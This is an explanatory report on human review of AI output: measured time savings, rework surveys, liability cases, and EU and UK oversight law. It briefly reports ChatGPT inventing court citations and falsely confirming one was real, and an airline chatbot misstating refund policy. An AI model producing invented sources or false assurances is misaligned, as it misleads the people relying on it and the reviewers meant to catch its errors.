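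OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted details such as the invoice amount and the buyer's name, and the system compared them with the claimant's form. It marked the item "No Verification Needed" if they matched and "Manual Check" if they didn't. About 10% of documents were in formats the system didn't support, so reviewers had to check those themselves.

In a test on 200 applications with about 7,000 fields, about 76% of fields needed no manual check, and 88% of the results were accurate. But that 76% includes fields where the system made an obvious mistake, such as a misplaced digit. Someone has to look at the field to notice the mistake, so the figure doesn't show that reviewers could safely skip three-quarters of the fields.

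Reviewer productivity rose by about 20%, much less than readers might expect from the 76%. Reviewers still had other work to do on each claim, and they may have looked at some of the matching fields anyway. Some reviewers lost confidence in the system after minor errors or false alerts. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, but there was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the drop.

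### Measured time savings

Some professional work takes far longer to review than the 12 minutes in Lijo's example. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), estimated the effect of review on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a task, and graders preferred its version to the expert's 39% of the time.

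If an expert reviews one draft and redoes the task whenever the draft is not good enough, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough takes about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. With the weaker GPT-4o, the first method was slower than working without AI.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these figures from separate measurements, without timing anyone through the whole process. The estimates may be too low, because a draft can be usable without being better than the expert's, and many faults need only a small repair. They also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic. GPT-5 is now an old model. If 80% of drafts were good enough, the first method would be about 2.1 times as fast. But as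 Lijo points out, even perfect drafts would make it only 3.6 times as fast unless review took less time.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, timed software developers working on their own projects. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a later study, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new participants took 4% less, though both results are also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks AI probably saved developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools.

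Developers' own estimates are much higher. The 349 technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) typically thought AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They may have spent some of the extra time on less important tasks. People can also misjudge the effect, as developers in the early 2025 study did by about 40 percentage points.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster, which avoided the problem of people choosing their own tasks. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. Running time is also easy to measure, so the task probably needed less review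 than most office work.

Across whole companies, review can cancel out much of the time saved on writing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied software work at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, developers added 30% more lines of code, but reviews took longer, more of the code needed revision, and the amount of finished work did not clearly increase. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that large gains in writing code shrank at the human stages before release.

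### Surveys of rework

Surveys suggest that checking and correcting AI output takes up much of the time it saves, but many of these surveys come from companies with products to sell. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports the first three findings below. The last is from The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026).

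| Sponsor | Finding |
|---|---|
| Sage, accounting software | 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week verifying AI output |
| Foxit, document software | Executives save 4.6 hours a week and spend 4 hours 20 minutes checking; other users save 3.6 hours and spend 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Workday, personnel and finance software | Correcting and rewriting poor output takes up 37% of the time saved |
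| BetterUp, coaching, with Stanford's Social Media Lab | 41% of 1,150 US workers had received "workslop" in the past month, and each case took almost two hours to sort out |

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. It saves one person time but creates extra work for colleagues, as with the reviewer who saves 12 minutes and causes 46 minutes of work for others. The BetterUp survey put the cost at $186 per worker a month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Those figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 41% of workers who received workslop, not to all workers. Both figures are based on people's own estimates of their time and pay.

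Epoch AI, which doesn't sell office software, surveyed workers about what they do with AI output. They used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor revisions, and redid most of the work in 5%. Few edits could mean that the output was good or that nobody checked it carefully.

A company can get better figures from its own work. For a month, it could randomly assign similar tasks to be done with or without AI and record the time spent drafting, checking and correcting each one, including corrections after delivery. An auditor who doesn't know which tasks used AI should then check the finished work from both groups, so that skipped checks don't count as time saved.

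## Who answers for the output

When an error gets past review and harms someone outside the company, the consequences can include compensation, a fine or a court sanction. Courts or regulators have to decide who was responsible for the output, and sometimes whether the person who approved it could really have checked it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim.

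In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had denied liability for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

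The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot probably wasn't a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology or on whether an employee reviewed the answer. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view of personal data, warning that companies remain responsible for protecting it even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

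### Invented citations in court

Lawyers answer personally for what they file. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings without reading the cases they cited. Six of the cases did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

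Some later penalties were heavier. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines did not deter lawyers enough and removed three from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. England's High Court warned in 2025 that it would also ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent such errors.

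Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps the *AI Hallucination Cases* database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had about 490 entries by late October 2025 and was growing by several a day. It can't include inventions that nobody noticed. Many entries involve people without a lawyer, who may not know how to look up a case.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

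Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Neither article sets a minimum time per item or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk directly. Even physicians trained to evaluate AI output scored lower when it contained planted errors, which is good reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

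artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, public benefits and policing. The list leaves out much ordinary office work, such as summarising contracts, drafting reports and answering customers' questions about products. The table compares some similar uses. Its employment examples come from the European Commission's *Employment* guidance.

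| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Scheduling their interviews |
| Giving lawyers work according to a score of their behaviour | Booking their desks or business travel |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
| Pricing life or health insurance | Drafting a home-insurance claims letter |

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that included a delay. The law firm Cooley reports that the final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical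 devices.

### Meaningful human involvement

Data protection law already applies to many decisions about people, including some that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. Adding a token reviewer doesn't take a decision outside this rule. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

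In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for not telling people enough about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case concerned automated systems that deactivated drivers' accounts. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

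The UK changed its version of the law on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance, gives criteria for this. The reviewer should:

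- assess the decision before it takes effect
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change it
- understand the system's logic and limits
- consider the data behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. A company that audits a random 5% of its decisions may learn a lot about its error rate, but the other 95% have had no human involvement.

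Most employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one example, a manager reads the applications the software marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicks the button, the ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

A hiring decision can fall outside the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions if a person genuinely reviews it. Under the AI Act, however, software that ranks applicants remains high-risk even if recruiters are free to ignore the ranking.

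### NIST's voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile* in 2024. It lists false output and over-reliance on AI among the risks, and suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after launch. The profile is voluntary, so a company can't be fined for ignoring it. But it is a useful checklist for office uses that Article 14 doesn't cover, and customers can write its recommendations into their contracts.

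### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made by algorithms alone, some told officials to use their own judgement, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green argued that research gives little reason to expect people to do what these policies ask. People often follow wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is.

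In Green's view, this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty system by saying that an official makes the final decision, so the policy helps legitimise a system that the agency perhaps should not use. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

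Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and its makers, even when the person had little control. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their job.

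An office reviewer can end up in the same position. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe staff who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, then send it to an expert who needs hours to correct it. Some reviewers said they sometimes "let it go" because they couldn't keep up. If such a report contains an invented source, the record will show that an expert approved it but probably won't show how many other reports the expert received that day.

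### The case for a named person

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Accountability for response time did not have this benefit. Naming a responsible reviewer may therefore do little to improve checking if the company measures only her speed.

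Naming a responsible person also gives anyone harmed someone to hold liable, since a model can't pay damages. This is a good argument against letting everyone blame the software, but the liable party doesn't have to be the reviewer. Moffatt recovered money from the airline without identifying any employee, and Deloitte repaid part of its fee as a company. An employer can usually pay more than a reviewer and also decides how much time she gets for the review.

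Green's premise doesn't hold for every kind of review. In one experiment, programmers who knew the subject fixed more than half of the silent defects, and lawyers can reliably find invented cases by looking each one up. But his objection applies wherever an organisation relies on a reviewer without finding out what she catches, and it makes sense to hold her responsible only if she had the means to do the job.

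### What a signature needs

At least five conditions have to hold before a reviewer's signature is good evidence of a check.

Reviewers need enough time to check the output. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. When the work exceeds the time available, reviewers skip some items or check all of them less thoroughly. Naito cites research on US patent examiners, who searched less and granted more patents after promotions that reduced their time per application. The additional patents tended to be less valid.

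The reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake. Tate and Yang warn that overloaded experts may resign and leave reviewing to junior colleagues, who trust AI output more and approve it faster.

A reviewer who can't open the source documents, such as a contract or an application, can judge only whether the output sounds right. The consultancy BCG recommends showing reviewers evidence against an output as well as evidence for it. In its example, an AI system approves a permit application because both supporting documents are present, but one may be incomplete.

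**Authority to refuse without penalty.** In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, consultant Dan Leiva says nobody will press the red button if doing so brings a penalty. Penalties can be small. For example, if approving takes one click but rejecting requires a form and a meeting, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve.

The system generates the logs that the AI Act requires, and they don't have to show which document the reviewer opened. A useful record of the review includes what the reviewer compared, which source she used, and what she left unchecked.

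If the employer hasn't provided these conditions, the manager who designed the process should answer for the resulting errors. The reviewer should still answer for carelessness or for claiming to have made checks she skipped.

### A recruiter with 200 applications a day

A supermarket chain receives 200 applications a day for delivery driver jobs. A model summarises each one and recommends an interview or a rejection, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Reading an application properly takes six minutes, so reading all 200 would take 20 hours. The recruiter has seven hours a day for this, so she can properly review 70 applications and at best glance at the other 130.

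| Condition | Current arrangement | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2.1 minutes for a six-minute task | A workload that fits the working day |
| Competence | She has mostly hired office staff | Training with experienced delivery managers |
| Sources | She sees the summary and has to open the application separately | The applicant's own words appear beside each requirement |
| Authority | Overruling the model needs a written reason and slows her down | Agreeing and disagreeing both need a short reason, and she has no speed target |
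| Record | Her name and the time of the click | The evidence she read, her decision and her reason |

The supermarket can make the workload fit without hiring anyone. Suppose 60 of the 200 applicants have no driving licence. A person can set a rule in advance that the job requires one, and ordinary software can apply it. If seeing the applicant's words beside each requirement also cuts the reading time to three minutes each, the other 140 applications take exactly 420 minutes. This leaves no time for difficult cases, so she would still need some help. These changes also won't be enough for long if the number of applications keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

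The supermarket can use the record to check whether the new arrangement works. BCG suggests comparing how often reviewers reject outputs with how often the outputs were wrong in tests. If experienced recruiters disagreed with 10% of the model's recommendations before launch, the reviewer would probably overrule about 14 of the 140 each day. If she overrules only two, either the model or the applicants have changed, or she has stopped reading carefully. Planting a few applications with known errors would help the supermarket find out which.

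If the supermarket keeps the original workload, it should stop describing the rejections as human decisions. UK law would generally let it automate them if it tells applicants and lets them challenge the result and get a human review. If the model rejects 150 people a day and 5% of them ask for a review, the recruiter would need about 45 minutes to read those applications properly. But applicants who don't suspect a mistake won't ask, so she would also need to read a random sample of the other rejections.
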